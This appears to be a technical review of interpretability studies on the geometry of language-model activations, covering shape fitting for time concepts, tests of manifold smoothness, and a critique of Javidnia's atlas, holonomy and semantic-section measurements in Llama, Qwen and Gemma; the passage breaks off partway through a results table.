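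Each shape is defined by the distances it implies between labels. Suppose dates run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. On a line, the distance between two dates is the difference δ between their labels, so the first and last days of the year are 1 apart. On a circle, the distance is

d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

which puts those two days together, and 1 January and 1 July about 2 apart. For clusters, the distance is 0 between items with the same label and 1 between all others.

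For each shape, SMDS looks for a linear map W, from activations to three dimensions, that reproduces these distances as closely as possible. It minimises

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)²

over all pairs of activations. The score, called stress, comes from activations that the fit did not use:

S = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

A perfect fit has a stress of 0, and the shape with the lowest stress wins.

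Tiblias and colleagues used prompts about three people doing something at different times, followed by a question such as who did it first. Dates usually formed a circle. Durations and frequencies fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, on which a day and a week are about as far apart as a week and a month. But the test labels were also spaced logarithmically, which may have produced this result.

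The shape also depended on the question. When the prompt asked who was born in a particular season, the same dates formed clusters by the end of the prompt.

The best-fitting shapes were largely the same in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B, and in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. There were exceptions. For example, a circle with discrete steps fitted dates best in the version of Llama 3.2 3B without instruction training. The evidence on model size comes only from Llama models, and the comparison across families covers only small models. These comparisons found similar kinds of shape across models but did not match individual features between them.

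Randomly shuffling the labels made the fits much worse. In a test on durations, stress rose from around 0.1 to around 0.6, so the method doesn't find a good fit in just any data. But competing shapes often had close scores, and the researchers had to resample repeatedly to choose the best one. SMDS also can't find a shape that nobody proposed.

The researchers tested whether the small space found by SMDS affects the model's answers by adding noise to it. Accuracy fell, while the same noise in random spaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model uses information in the space, but not that the shape of that information matters, since noise would also disrupt the same information in a different arrangement.

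### Are neighbourhoods smooth?

Researchers often call these shapes manifolds. A manifold has the same number of dimensions everywhere and looks flat up close, as the Earth's surface does. Bhalla and colleagues say the term is partly a convention and partly a hope.

*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests whether the vectors that models look up for each token before the first layer lie on a smooth manifold. The method counts how many other tokens lie within a given distance of one token. If points are evenly spread on a flat two-dimensional surface, doubling the distance multiplies the count by four; in three dimensions, it multiplies the count by eight. On a log-log plot of count against distance, a smooth neighbourhood therefore gives a straight line whose slope is the number of dimensions. A significant change in slope is evidence against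 a smooth manifold.

The test rejected smoothness around 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma 7B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral 7B and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia 6.9B. Many of these tokens were word fragments or could only begin a word. A weaker hypothesis, which lets the slope fall but not rise as distance grows, failed for 0 to 19 tokens per model.

Only about one token in a thousand failed the test, but finding no irregularity at the other tokens doesn't prove there is none. A failure can mean either a sharp point or a smooth surface that curves too tightly for the test. The estimated number of dimensions also varied widely between tokens, which is further evidence against one manifold for the whole vocabulary.

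These results concern the input vectors, whereas MFA and SMDS mostly study later layers. Robinson and colleagues prove that irregularities can persist into the output under certain conditions, but they did not run the test on the activations in between. MFA does not need a perfectly smooth surface, since its clouds are only approximations, but varying dimensions would still be a problem for a mixture that gives every region ten axes.

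### Matching directions between regions

A local account needs a rule for matching directions between regions, and even a good description of each region doesn't provide one. In the two-region example, A's axis was (0, 2) and B's was (2, 0). Both axes could represent sentiment, or they could represent unrelated features. The density is the same in either case, so fitting it more accurately would not show which is true.

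When a region has several axes, even their order and orientation are arbitrary, because rotating them changes Wₖ to WₖQ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, but leaves WₖWₖᵀ and therefore the density unchanged. So the third axis in one region has no special relation to the third axis in another. The distance between two regions' centres can indicate that their themes are related, but not which of their directions correspond.

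When a feature is labelled, researchers can fit a direction for it in each region separately, and the shared label links those directions. For unlabelled features, they need another link, such as the overlap between regions.

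## How are the local pieces of an activation space connected?

*A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, March 2026) divides one layer's activations into charts, which are clusters that each have their own small set of axes, and links each pair of overlapping charts with a fitted rotation. The charts and their links form an atlas. Javidnia reports that axes carried from chart to chart around a closed loop usually come back rotated. If so, no single set of axes can agree with all the links at once.

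### Building the atlas

The main experiment studied layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a 2024 model whose activations have 3,072 entries. Javidnia built the atlas in five steps:

1. Run Wikipedia prose, English web text and computer code through the frozen model, and keep about 200,000 token activations.
2. Group the activations into 128 clusters, which become the charts.
3. Link each cluster's centre to its six nearest neighbours, which gives 580 links.
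4. Fit PCA in each chart and keep the 32 leading axes. They form the columns of a matrix B, so an activation x has the coordinates Bᵀx in that chart.
5. For each link, collect the activations whose nearest and second-nearest centres are the two linked clusters. These are the overlap set.

Clustering puts each activation in exactly one chart, so the charts don't literally overlap. The overlap set contains the activations near the border, which both charts can describe with their own axes. Javidnia found that fits on border activations were more stable than fits on all the activations in both clusters.

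Most links had too few border activations to be useful. Javidnia required at least 256, and only 192 of the 580 links gave a usable fit. The largest connected group has 90 charts and 173 links, and all the loops measured in Llama lie inside it.

### Two rotations for every link

Suppose a link joins charts u and v. Let Zᵤ hold the coordinates of the overlap activations in chart u, one column per activation, and let Zᵥ hold the coordinates of the same activations in chart v. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large entries, finds a matrix T that predicts the second from the first:

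T = ZᵥZᵤᵀ(ZᵤZᵤᵀ + λI)⁻¹, with λ = 0.01

T can stretch directions as well as turn them. To remove the stretching, Javidnia replaces T with the nearest orthogonal matrix, Q, using the same factorisation as in the Procrustes problem. Q can include a reflection, but it is convenient to call it a rotation.

Javidnia then computes a second rotation, P, from the axes alone. P is the orthogonal matrix nearest to BᵥᵀBᵤ, which contains the cosine similarity between every axis of v and every axis of u. In this framework, Q is the transport, which maps directions from one chart to the next, and P is a fixed guess about which directions correspond.

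P could equally well be the transport. *Vector Diffusion Maps and the Connection Laplacian* (Singer and Wu, 2011) constructs the same matrix from local PCA axes and proves that, for nearby points on a smooth manifold, it approximates parallel transport, the standard way in geometry to carry a direction along a curved surface without turning it. The proof assumes small neighbourhoods and as many axes as the manifold has dimensions, and clusters of activations with 32 axes each may not meet either condition. Still, P has theoretical support, and a disagreement between P and Q doesn't show which is wrong.

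The two rotations would be nearly identical if the overlap activations lay entirely within u's 32 axes, because the regression would then give almost exactly BᵥᵀBᵤ. They differ because activations also have components outside those axes, and these components can correlate with the coordinates inside them. Some of the difference may therefore come from keeping only 32 of the 3,072 axes.

### Shearing

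Javidnia calls the disagreement between Q and P shearing:

D_shear = ‖Q − P‖ / (2√k)

Here k is the number of axes per chart, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Shearing is 0 when the rotations agree and 1 when they send every vector in opposite directions. With two axes per chart, if P turns by 10 degrees and Q by 40, shearing is sin(15°), or about 0.26. Two unrelated random rotations give about 0.71.

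The rotation g = PᵀQ expresses the same disagreement. It carries a direction from u to v with Q, then back to u by reversing P. In the example, g rotates directions by 30 degrees.

### Holonomy

Suppose a person stands at the north pole with an arrow that points south along the Greenwich meridian. They walk to the equator, a quarter of the way round it to the east, and back to the pole, without turning the arrow relative to the ground. The arrow returns rotated by 90 degrees, pointing along a different meridian, whereas on flat ground it would return unchanged. This rotation is called the holonomy of the loop, and it shows that the surface is curved.

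For a loop of charts, Javidnia multiplies the matrices g of successive links and measures how far the product is from the identity matrix I:

h = g_L ··· g₂g₁

D_hol = ‖h − I‖ / √(2k)

The square of this number is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a direction and its image under h. For example, a value of 0.554 means an average cosine of 0.69, which is what turning every direction by about 46 degrees would give.

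D_hol can exceed 1, although Javidnia states that it runs from 0 to 1. If h reverses every direction, ‖h − I‖ is 2√k and D_hol is √2, or about 1.41. A random rotation gives about 1, because it sends directions to unrelated ones, with an average cosine of 0. A value near 1 therefore means that none of the original orientation survives.

An earlier measure, from Sevetlidis and Pavlidis's *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* (2026), does have the 0-to-1 range that Javidnia describes, because it divides by twice the square root of the number of dimensions. On that scale, 0.554 would be 0.39. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis measured holonomy in image classifiers by moving the input around a small loop, while Richards measured it in Gemma 2 2B on planes built from SAE directions.

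### Jamming

Javidnia's third measurement, jamming, concerns single charts. It divides the number of active features in a chart by the effective number of dimensions that matter for predicting the next token. Javidnia estimates the number of dimensions from how sensitive the prediction error is to changes in the activation. When a chart has more active features than effective dimensions, some interference is unavoidable. Javidnia proved a minimum amount of interference for 35 of 40 charts in Llama, 38 in Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct and all 40 in Gemma 2 2B IT. The jamming score correlated with measured interference at 0.63 in Llama but at only 0.03 in Qwen and −0.08 in Gemma, so it doesn't predict interference in general.

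### Results across models and layers

Javidnia repeated the analysis on Qwen and Gemma with the same texts, settings and layer number. The last column of the table comes from a control on Llama that replaces each chart's PCA axes with random ones.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama, random axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts in largest group | 90 | 78 | 106 | 90 |
| Independent loops | 84 | 61 | 80 | 84 |
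| Mean holonomy | 0.554 | 0.690 | 0.546 | 1.002 |
| Highest holonomy | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.790 | 1.045 |
| Median shearing | 0.208 | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.644 |

Qwen has the most holonomy and the most shearing. But the figures also change from layer to layer within one model, as a second experiment on Llama showed:

| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean holonomy | 0.668 | 0.578 | 0.430 | 0.554 | 0.607 | 0.588 |
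| Median shearing | 0.262 | 0.214 | 0.162 | 0.206 | 0.208 | 0.225 |
| Independent loops | 24 | 76 | 101 | 84 | 85 | 80 |

(The layer-16 shearing differs slightly from the first table because it covers 183 links instead of 173.)

Holonomy is lowest at layer 12 and higher in earlier and later layers. It varies by up to 0.24 between layers, more than the largest gap between models (0.14). Layer 16 is at a different relative depth in each model, since Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, Qwen 2.5 3B has 36 and Gemma 2 2B has 26. Qwen's higher figure may therefore reflect the choice of layer as much as the model family. Comparing the full layer profiles of all three models would help to separate these two effects.

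In Llama's layer 16, the mean changes little when the settings change. It stayed between 0.537 and 0.576 for atlases of 64, 128 and 256 clusters with 16 or 32 axes. Linking each centre to four neighbours gave 0.551, and linking it to eight gave 0.582. Across five random seeds for the later stages of the analysis, the mean ranged from 0.545 to 0.558. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a lucky choice of settings, though a systematic error in the method could be just as stable.

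### Badly conditioned links

Some links determine their rotation Q poorly, because a small change in T can change Q a great deal. Suppose T leaves the first of two axes unchanged and shrinks the second to 0.01 of its length. Q, the nearest orthogonal matrix to T, is then the identity. If noise changes the 0.01 to −0.01, Q flips the second axis.

Javidnia therefore tried removing links whose T shrinks any direction too much:

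| Smallest stretch allowed | Charts | Links | Loops | Mean holonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 90 | 173 | 84 | 0.554 |
| 0.010 | 84 | 129 | 46 | 0.517 |
| 0.015 | 62 | 90 | 29 | 0.508 |
| 0.020 | 59 | 75 | 17 | 0.456 |

Stricter filters gave lower holonomy, which suggests that poorly determined links inflate the measured holonomy. It's hard to say by how much, because filtering also removes most of the loops, and the 17 that remain may not be typical.

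Even the strictest filter accepts a link that preserves only 2% of a direction's length, and Q then gives that direction the same weight as one that T preserves completely. In many pairs of neighbouring charts, at least one axis of one chart seems to have almost no counterpart in the other. A method that carried over only the directions both charts share would avoid assigning a rotation to such axes.

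### The spanning-tree identity

Javidnia's first theoretical result shows how to read the holonomy of a loop from a single link. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects every chart without forming a loop. In Llama's largest group, the tree has 89 links, and adding any one of the other 84 links to it closes one loop.

By the theorem, one can choose a matrix U for each chart so that UᵥgUᵤᵀ is the identity on every tree link. The construction starts at any chart with U = I and moves outward along the tree, setting Uᵥ = Uᵤgᵀ at each step. On each remaining link, the same expression then equals the holonomy of the loop that the link closes. Physicists use similar constructions in lattice calculations. *Exploring gauge-fixing conditions with gradient-based optimization*, by Detmold, Kanwar and colleagues, includes such "maximal tree gauges" in its family of schemes.

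The numerical check confirms that the code multiplies matrices correctly, but it isn't evidence of meaningful structure in the model, because the algebraic relation it tests holds for any orthogonal matrices. The tree links differed from the identity matrix by about 0.000016 on average, and the remaining links matched their loops' holonomy to within about 0.0000003. The random-axes control passed just as well, with an average difference of 0.000015 on the tree links.

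The same applies to a theorem about shearing, which gives a lower bound on how differently Q and P carry the overlap activations:

(1/n)‖(Q − P)Zᵤ‖² ≥ λ_min · ‖Q − P‖²

where n is the number of activations in the overlap and λ_min is the smallest average squared coordinate along any direction in chart u. Javidnia found no violations, as the algebra guarantees. The left side was typically about eight times the right, so the bound is also rather loose.

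### Does holonomy depend on the choice of axes?

In physics, a gauge is a choice of axes made separately at each point, and a gauge-invariant quantity is the same for every choice. Measurements of a model made with an atlas need to be gauge-invariant, so rotating a chart's axes shouldn't change them. The orientation of these axes is arbitrary, and PCA can return any axis pointing the opposite way.

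Javidnia presents holonomy as gauge-invariant and takes the tree identity as evidence that it isn't an artefact of coordinates. To test this, let each chart c rotate its coordinates by its own matrix R_c. For a link from u to v, both fitted rotations change in the same way:

Q → RᵥQRᵤᵀ

P → RᵥPRᵤᵀ

Substituting these into g = PᵀQ gives

g → (RᵤPᵀRᵥᵀ)(RᵥQRᵤᵀ) = RᵤgRᵤᵀ

The rotation of chart v cancels, leaving a conjugation, which is the same turn described in the rotated axes of chart u. Conjugation doesn't change the size of a turn, so shearing is gauge-invariant.

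The trouble starts when a loop has several links. Write Q₂₁ for the transport from chart 1 to chart 2, and consider a loop through charts 1, 2 and 3. The product of the transports becomes

(R₁Q₁₃R₃ᵀ)(R₃Q₃₂R₂ᵀ)(R₂Q₂₁R₁ᵀ) = R₁(Q₁₃Q₃₂Q₂₁)R₁ᵀ

The rotations at charts 2 and 3 cancel. The product is only conjugated at the base, chart 1, and its distance from the identity stays the same. For the matrices g, the product becomes

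(R₃g₁₃R₃ᵀ)(R₂g₃₂R₂ᵀ)(R₁g₂₁R₁ᵀ)

Here nothing cancels between neighbouring factors, so the result depends on how each chart's axes happen to be oriented.

An example with two axes per chart shows the size of the effect. Suppose g₂₁ and g₃₂ each turn by 30 degrees and g₁₃ turns by −60. The turns add up to 0, so holonomy is 0. PCA could equally have given one axis in chart 2 the opposite sign, which would make g₃₂ a turn of −30 degrees. The total would then be −60 degrees and holonomy would be 0.71, even though the activations would be the same.

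The underlying problem is that each g maps a chart to itself, so multiplying g₃₂ by g₂₁ treats coordinates in chart 1 as coordinates in chart 2. This assumes, for example, that the third axis of one chart is the third axis of the other, an assumption that an atlas is meant to avoid.

Javidnia proves invariance under a different change, g → UᵥgUᵤᵀ, which would be correct if g carried directions from u to v. The theorem is valid, but it doesn't cover the changes of axes that PCA allows. The loop product of the g's does keep its size if every chart receives the same rotation. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis prove this kind of invariance for their own measure, where a gauge transformation is one change of axes for a whole layer. An atlas needs invariance even when each chart is rotated differently, because PCA orients each chart separately.

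The reported holonomy figures therefore depend on an arbitrary set of PCA orientations as well as on the atlas. Multiplying the transports (the Q's) instead fixes this. *Semantic Sections*, Javidnia's follow-up that classifies features by whether they close around loops, defines the loop this way.

### Could shearing alone explain the figures?

It's possible to predict what D_hol would be if the axes really were arbitrary. If each chart's axes have a random orientation within their own 32-dimensional space, and every link in a loop of L links has shearing s, the average of D_hol² is

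1 − (1 − 2s²)ᴸ

Llama's average shearing of 0.20 gives a typical holonomy of 0.47 for loops of three links, 0.53 for four and 0.58 for five. The reported mean of 0.554 lies between the last two, so shearing plus arbitrary orientation would be enough to produce it if the loops typically have four or five links. Holonomy also follows shearing across models and layers. Qwen is highest on both and Gemma lowest, and among Llama's layers, layer 12 is lowest on both. The holonomy figures may therefore add little information to the shearing figures.

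A direct test would rotate each chart's axes at random within their own space and repeat the measurement. The random-axes control instead replaced the axes with random directions from the full 3,072-dimensional space, so neighbouring charts no longer described the same part of it. Two random sets of 32 directions barely overlap in a space that large, so the rotations fitted between them are also close to random, and the expected holonomy is about 1. The control does show that PCA axes in neighbouring charts are related, but the holonomy it gives is the value for complete disorder.

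Showing path dependence also requires a baseline value for no twist, obtained by running the same pipeline on data with similar noise and overlap sizes but with charts that fit together perfectly. If that baseline were 0.5, a measured 0.554 would be very weak evidence of path dependence.

Grant and Wang ran checks closer to this on a related loop measure, which compares groups of paraphrased sentences using eight axes for each group. On artificial data with no twist, their pipeline returned almost exactly 0. On four language models, it returned values equivalent to 0.63 to 0.78 on Javidnia's scale. But when they shuffled which paraphrases belonged to which fact, the values were nearly as high, at 0.61 to 0.71, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The measured twist also shrank as they added samples. They had at most six samples per group, too few to determine a rotation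 of eight axes, so noise explains some of the measured twist.

Sampling noise is a smaller problem for Javidnia's links, which have at least 256 activations for 32 axes. In one loop, increasing the resampled activations per link from 256 to 4,000 lowered holonomy from 0.486 to 0.445, with most of the drop occurring by 512 activations. In another loop, holonomy fell from 0.568 to 0.530. More data would therefore lower holonomy somewhat but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

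Errors that don't shrink with more data are harder to rule out. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis found that allowing reflections, or using different neighbours at the two ends of a step, produced holonomy that did not vanish even for tiny loops. Javidnia's rotations can include reflections. Javidnia fits Q using the same overlap activations in both charts, but the charts' axes come from separate clusters. Forbidding reflections wouldn't work in an atlas, because PCA can flip an axis in one chart but not in the next, and Q must be able to undo that flip.

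### Linear maps and topology

Javidnia acknowledges that the results depend on P, which is only a stand-in for the true correspondence between charts. A different P would give different shearing and, since g contains P, different holonomy.

The transports are also linear. If the true relation between two charts is curved but consistent, a linear fit will miss part of it, and the error may appear as shearing. Javidnia chose linear maps because they are easy to analyse, and suggests that some charts may need nonlinear ones.

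The atlas result concerns one set of fitted rotations, measured against one choice of P. A different way of carrying directions might bring them back unchanged, and Javidnia does not claim that activation space has a twisted topology. On a Möbius strip, which does have one, an arrow pointing across the strip comes back reversed after one trip round, however smoothly one carries it.

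## When can local versions of a meaning be joined into one?

Sentiment might have one direction in a chart of film reviews and a different one in a neighbouring chart. The two directions can still belong to one feature if the transport between the charts maps the first onto the second. Javidnia's follow-up to the atlas paper calls a family of directions that fit together this way a semantic section, and tests the fit by transporting directions around loops of charts.

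The test applies to one direction at a time, so it is easier to pass than a test that requires a loop to rotate nothing. A loop of charts can rotate most directions and leave a few unchanged, just as a spinning globe leaves the line through its poles in place. An atlas with a lot of holonomy may therefore still contain features whose local versions can be joined into one.

### Defining a section

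A semantic section covers a connected group of charts, called its support. For each chart c in the support, it specifies one nonzero vector, s_c, in that chart's own coordinates. Only the line spanned by s_c matters, so multiplying s_c by any nonzero number leaves the section unchanged.

Let Qᵥᵤ be the transport from chart u to chart v. The edge defect is

δᵥᵤ = min over σ = ±1 of ‖ Qᵥᵤsᵤ/‖Qᵥᵤsᵤ‖ − σ sᵥ/‖sᵥ‖ ‖

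The gap is the distance between the vector carried from u to v and the vector at v, after scaling both to length 1 and choosing the sign that brings them closer. If the two lines meet at an angle θ, the gap is 2 sin(θ/2). It is 0 for a perfect match and about 1.41 at right angles. Two unrelated directions in a chart with 32 axes typically give about 1.3.

The loop defect is the same measurement for a whole loop γ that starts and ends at chart c. With Q_γ as the product of the transports along the loop,

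Δ_γ = min over σ = ±1 of ‖ Q_γs_c/‖Q_γs_c‖ − σ s_c/‖s_c‖ ‖

This is the holonomy of a single direction. Unlike the holonomy values in Javidnia's atlas paper, it does not depend on how PCA orients each chart's axes. Rotating a chart's coordinates changes s_c and the transports together, so both defects stay the same.

The formulas discard some information. They give a direction with almost no counterpart in the next chart as much weight as one that carries over fully. They also ignore sign, so an arrow that comes back reversed, as on a Möbius strip, has a loop defect of 0, even though for sentiment a reversal would swap favourable and hostile. The definition could have kept track of sign, since the transports already correct for axes that PCA has flipped.

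The word "section" comes from sheaf theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when local data fit together. *Sheaf-theoretic Signal Processing on Graphs* (2026) defines a global section as an assignment of vectors that exactly satisfies every map between neighbours.

### Any vector extends over a tree

If the charts and links form a tree, meaning that they contain no loops, every starting vector extends to a section with no defects at all:

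1. Pick any chart r and any nonzero vector s_r in it.
2. For each neighbour v of r, let sᵥ be the vector that the transport delivers from r. The edge defect is 0, because the carried vector and the chosen vector are identical.
3. Continue outwards in the same way. A tree has exactly one path from r to each chart, so no chart ever receives two vectors that could disagree.

The argument does not depend on what the starting vector means, so a random vector would extend just as well. Low edge defects on a tree are therefore not evidence that a direction represents anything.

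An atlas with its transports is an example of a connection graph, which is a network with an orthogonal matrix on every link. *Random Walks, Conductance, and Resistance for the Connection Graph Laplacian* (Cloninger, Mishne and colleagues, 2023) proves that any connection graph allows the change of axes behind the spanning-tree identity. The tree result for single vectors follows, because after this change a section can have the same coordinates in every chart.

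### Loops can produce conflicts

Adding a link between two charts of a tree creates a second route between them, and carrying a vector along the two routes may give different results. A starting vector is path-independent if, for each chart, all routes to that chart give the same result. This is true exactly when every loop from the starting chart back to itself leaves the vector unchanged.

Suppose first that all routes agree. Staying at r and following a loop from r back to r are both routes from r to r, so they must agree. Staying at r leaves the vector unchanged, so the loop does too.

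Now suppose that every loop closes, and take two routes, A and B, from r to some chart v. Carrying s_r out along A and back along B makes a loop, so the result is s_r. Carrying s_r out along B reverses the return trip, so it gives the same vector at v as carrying s_r along A.

The second half of the proof assumes that the transport along a link in one direction is the inverse of the transport in the other. Cloninger and colleagues include this in their definition of a connection graph, but fitted transports don't automatically have the property. The regression in the atlas paper adjusts for the spread of activations in the starting chart, so fitting u to v and v to u separately generally gives rotations that are not inverses. Fitting each link once and using the transpose in the other direction avoids the problem.

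It isn't necessary to test every loop. Each link outside a spanning tree closes one loop, and all other loops are combinations of these. The number of independent loops is therefore

links − charts + 1

A ring of six charts has six links and one independent loop. One more link across the middle makes it two.

*Learning the Structure of Connection Graphs* (2025) calls a connection graph consistent when the matrices round every loop multiply to the identity. In a consistent atlas, every vector in every chart would extend to a section. An inconsistent atlas may still have some that do. Cloninger and colleagues prove that the coordinates of any connection graph split into two parts: a number of dimensions, ρ, in which every loop closes, and a remainder in which no vector extends consistently to the whole graph. To find ρ, consider the total mismatch over all links,

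E(s) = Σ wᵤᵥ ‖sᵥ − Qᵥᵤsᵤ‖²

where wᵤᵥ is a positive weight for each link. E is 0 exactly when every link matches, and ρ is the number of independent solutions with E = 0, which standard linear algebra can compute.

With noisy transports, an exact solution will almost never exist, but one could minimise E over the possible assignments. Javidnia instead searches outwards from many starting points. The advantage is that this search can find a section covering only a few charts, whereas minimising E fits the whole atlas at once.

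### The search procedure

Javidnia ran the same search on the layer-16 atlases of Llama, Qwen and Gemma from the earlier paper:

1. **Choose seeds.** Take each of the 32 axes in each of the first 16 charts as a starting vector. This gives 512 seeds per model.
2. **Carry each seed outwards** through at most eight links, using only links with at least 256 activations in the overlap.
3. **Average where routes meet.** If several routes reach a chart, flip signs so that the incoming vectors point roughly the same way, add them, and scale the sum to length 1. Do this twice.
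4. **Prune.** Remove links with an edge defect above 0.25 and charts with a path defect above 0.25. The path defect is the gap between a chart's averaged vector and the seed carried straight there along a single path. Keep only the charts still connected to the seed.
5. **Count the independent loops** in what remains.
6. **Classify** the result as one of four types.
7. **Merge duplicates**, since different seeds often lead to nearly the same section.

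The seeds are PCA axes, and no later step checks what a direction represents, so a section might not track any meaning. The seeds also cover only 16 of the 128 charts. Javidnia describes the search as a controlled comparison between models, not a complete list of sections.

Averaging replaces conflicting directions with one that lies between them. Suppose one route gives the direction (0.6, 0.8) and another gives (−0.8, −0.6). Flipping the sign of the second gives (0.8, 0.6), and the average, scaled to length 1, is (0.71, 0.71). After the flip, the two directions are 16 degrees apart, but each is only 8 degrees from the average. This compromise is sensible if the disagreement is noise, but the edge defects after averaging understate how much the routes disagreed.

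Step 2 does not filter out badly conditioned links, so some sections may fail to close because of one poorly determined rotation.

In step 7, two candidates count as duplicates if they have the same type, their supports overlap by at least 0.75, and their summary statistics, such as mean edge defect, differ by at most 0.05. The overlap measure is the Jaccard index, the number of charts in both supports divided by the number in either. If two supports have seven charts each and share six, their index is 6/8, or 0.75, which just meets the overlap threshold. Javidnia keeps the strongest candidate in each group of duplicates, preferring larger supports, then more loops, then lower defects.

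### The four types

The classification uses averages over all the links and loops in a support:

| Type | Charts | Independent loops | Mean edge defect | Mean loop defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globalizable | at least 6 | at least 1 | at most 0.16 | at most 0.35 |
| Twisted | at least 4 | at least 1 | at most 0.18 | at least 0.35 |
| Tree-local | at least 4 | 0 | at most 0.18 | none to measure |
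| Fragile | anything else | | | |

An edge defect of 0.16 corresponds to an angle of about 9 degrees, 0.18 to about 10, and the pruning limit of 0.25 to about 14.

Globalizable and twisted sections both match across links, but globalizable sections return unchanged after going around a loop, whereas twisted sections return changed. Tree-local sections have no loops, so their only test is the tree argument, which any vector passes.

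The name "fragile" is misleading for some of the supports it covers. A ring of five charts that closes perfectly counts as fragile because it is too small to be globalizable, has too little loop defect to be twisted, and has a loop, so it can't be tree-local. If the same ring turned directions by 24 degrees, it would count as twisted. The rules can therefore classify a support of four or five charts as twisted when its loop fails to close, but not as globalizable when the loop closes.

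### Six charts in a ring

Cloninger and colleagues show that, with suitable axes, the transport around any single ring leaves some directions unchanged, reverses others, and rotates the rest by fixed angles within separate planes. One such plane is enough to illustrate this classification.

If six charts form a ring and each transport turns directions in this plane by 3 degrees, a full loop turns them by 18 degrees. If the section has the vector (1, 0) in every chart, carrying it across one link gives (0.999, 0.052), so every edge defect is 2 sin(1.5°), or about 0.05. Carrying it around the whole ring gives (0.951, 0.309), so the loop defect is 2 sin(9°), or about 0.31. The section is globalizable.

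Now if each link turns directions by 4 degrees, the edge defects rise only to 0.07, but the total turn is 24 degrees and the loop defect is 0.42. The section is twisted, although each link still matches much more closely than the rules require. Small errors on individual links can add up round a loop, so the edge defects alone would not reveal the twist.

The boundary between the two types is the angle at which 2 sin(θ/2) = 0.35, which is about 20 degrees.

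Using the same vector in every chart spreads the mismatch evenly and gives the smallest E when all links have equal weight. Javidnia's averaging may spread it less evenly. In the first example, if the seed is in chart 1 and the routes meet only in chart 4, the two links next to chart 4 are off by 9 degrees each and the other four match exactly. The mean edge defect is still 0.05.

Larger turns have a surprising result. If every link turns directions by 6 degrees, the seed arrives in chart 4 after three links, 18 degrees away from the section's vector there. The path defect is 0.31, so the search prunes chart 4. The remaining five charts form a chain with no loop:

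| Total turn | Mean edge defect | Loop defect | Path defect at chart 4 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18° | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.16 | Globalizable |
| 24° | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.21 | Twisted |
| 36° | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.31 (pruned) | Tree-local |

In this ring, only turns between about 20 and 29 degrees produce a twisted section. A stronger twist removes the evidence of itself.

Larger supports have a similar limit. In a loop made of two retained paths from the seed and one link between their ends, the pruning rule allows a mismatch of about 14 degrees on each path and 14 on the link, so the loop can turn the seed by at most 43 degrees. Pruning removes a chart or a link from any loop that would turn it further. The twisted examples that Javidnia describes in detail have mean loop defects between 0.37 and 0.40, or turns of 21 to 23 degrees, so they are just past the boundary for counting as twisted.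 A count of twisted sections will therefore miss the most twisted directions, and some tree-local sections may be what pruning left of loops with much larger turns.

A single loop can also close by chance. A random rotation of 32 axes turns directions within about 16 separate planes, with angles spread fairly evenly between 0 and 180 degrees. The smallest angle is usually below 20 degrees, so almost any ring contains some direction that would pass the test. A direction chosen beforehand is much less likely to pass by chance, because a random rotation would typically leave it with a loop defect of about 1.3. One direction is even less likely to close around several independent loops. Javidnia's seeds are chosen beforehand, which guards against chance passes, but the averaging and pruning then adjust the section to fit.

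### Exact theory and approximate labels

The theorem about path independence requires every loop defect to be exactly 0, but the label "globalizable" requires only a mean of at most 0.35. Two routes to the same chart may therefore give directions 20 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.94. A single loop can be worse, because the threshold applies to the mean. If eight of a support's nine loops closed perfectly and the ninth turned the direction by 40 degrees, the mean loop defect would be only 0.08.

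Javidnia responds that the thresholds are a first attempt to apply the theory's distinctions to real measurements, and that the theory doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Javidnia also repeated the classification with loop cut-offs of 0.30 and 0.40, which correspond to turns of about 17 and 23 degrees.

Some tolerance is necessary because transports fitted to real activations contain noise, and a cut-off of 0 would leave no globalizable sections. A cosine similarity of 0.94 is close enough for many practical purposes, such as steering. But the twisted ring with a turn of 24 degrees, which is just over the cut-off, has a similarity of 0.91, and that is close enough for the same purposes. The two labels therefore make a difference of a few degrees look like a difference in kind.

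Allowing approximate matches also makes the result depend on how one measures mismatch on the links. *Sheaf-theoretic Signal Processing on Graphs* notes that this choice does not change the set of exact global sections. Javidnia's averages, for example, give every link equal weight, whether its transport comes from 256 activations or from several thousand.

Longer loops can also accumulate more error. The atlas paper proves that the error in a product of rotations is at most the sum of the errors in each rotation. If noise turns each transport by up to 3 degrees, a loop of six links can be off by as much as 18 degrees and a loop of twelve by as much as 36. Independent errors will partly cancel, but longer loops will still tend to have larger defects, so they will find it harder to meet a fixed cut-off of 0.35. A no-twist baseline, which the atlas figures also need, could supply a separate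 cut-off for each loop length. A section would then count as twisted only if its loops turned directions by more than noise alone could.

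## How many sections were found in Llama, Qwen and Gemma?

Javidnia's search started from 512 directions in each model and, after merging duplicates, found 36 sections in Llama, 24 in Qwen and 66 in Gemma. Most were fragile. Only Gemma had more than one globalizable section, and twisted sections were rare in all three models.

The table shows the counts under the default thresholds. Javidnia repeated the classification under 27 combinations of thresholds, and the brackets give the lowest and highest counts. Javidnia gives only the default counts for Llama's layer 20. At the other layers, a count without brackets was the same under every combination.

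| Model and layer | Globalizable | Twisted | Tree-local | Fragile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 16 | 1 (0–1) | 1 | 2 | 32 (32–33) | 36 |
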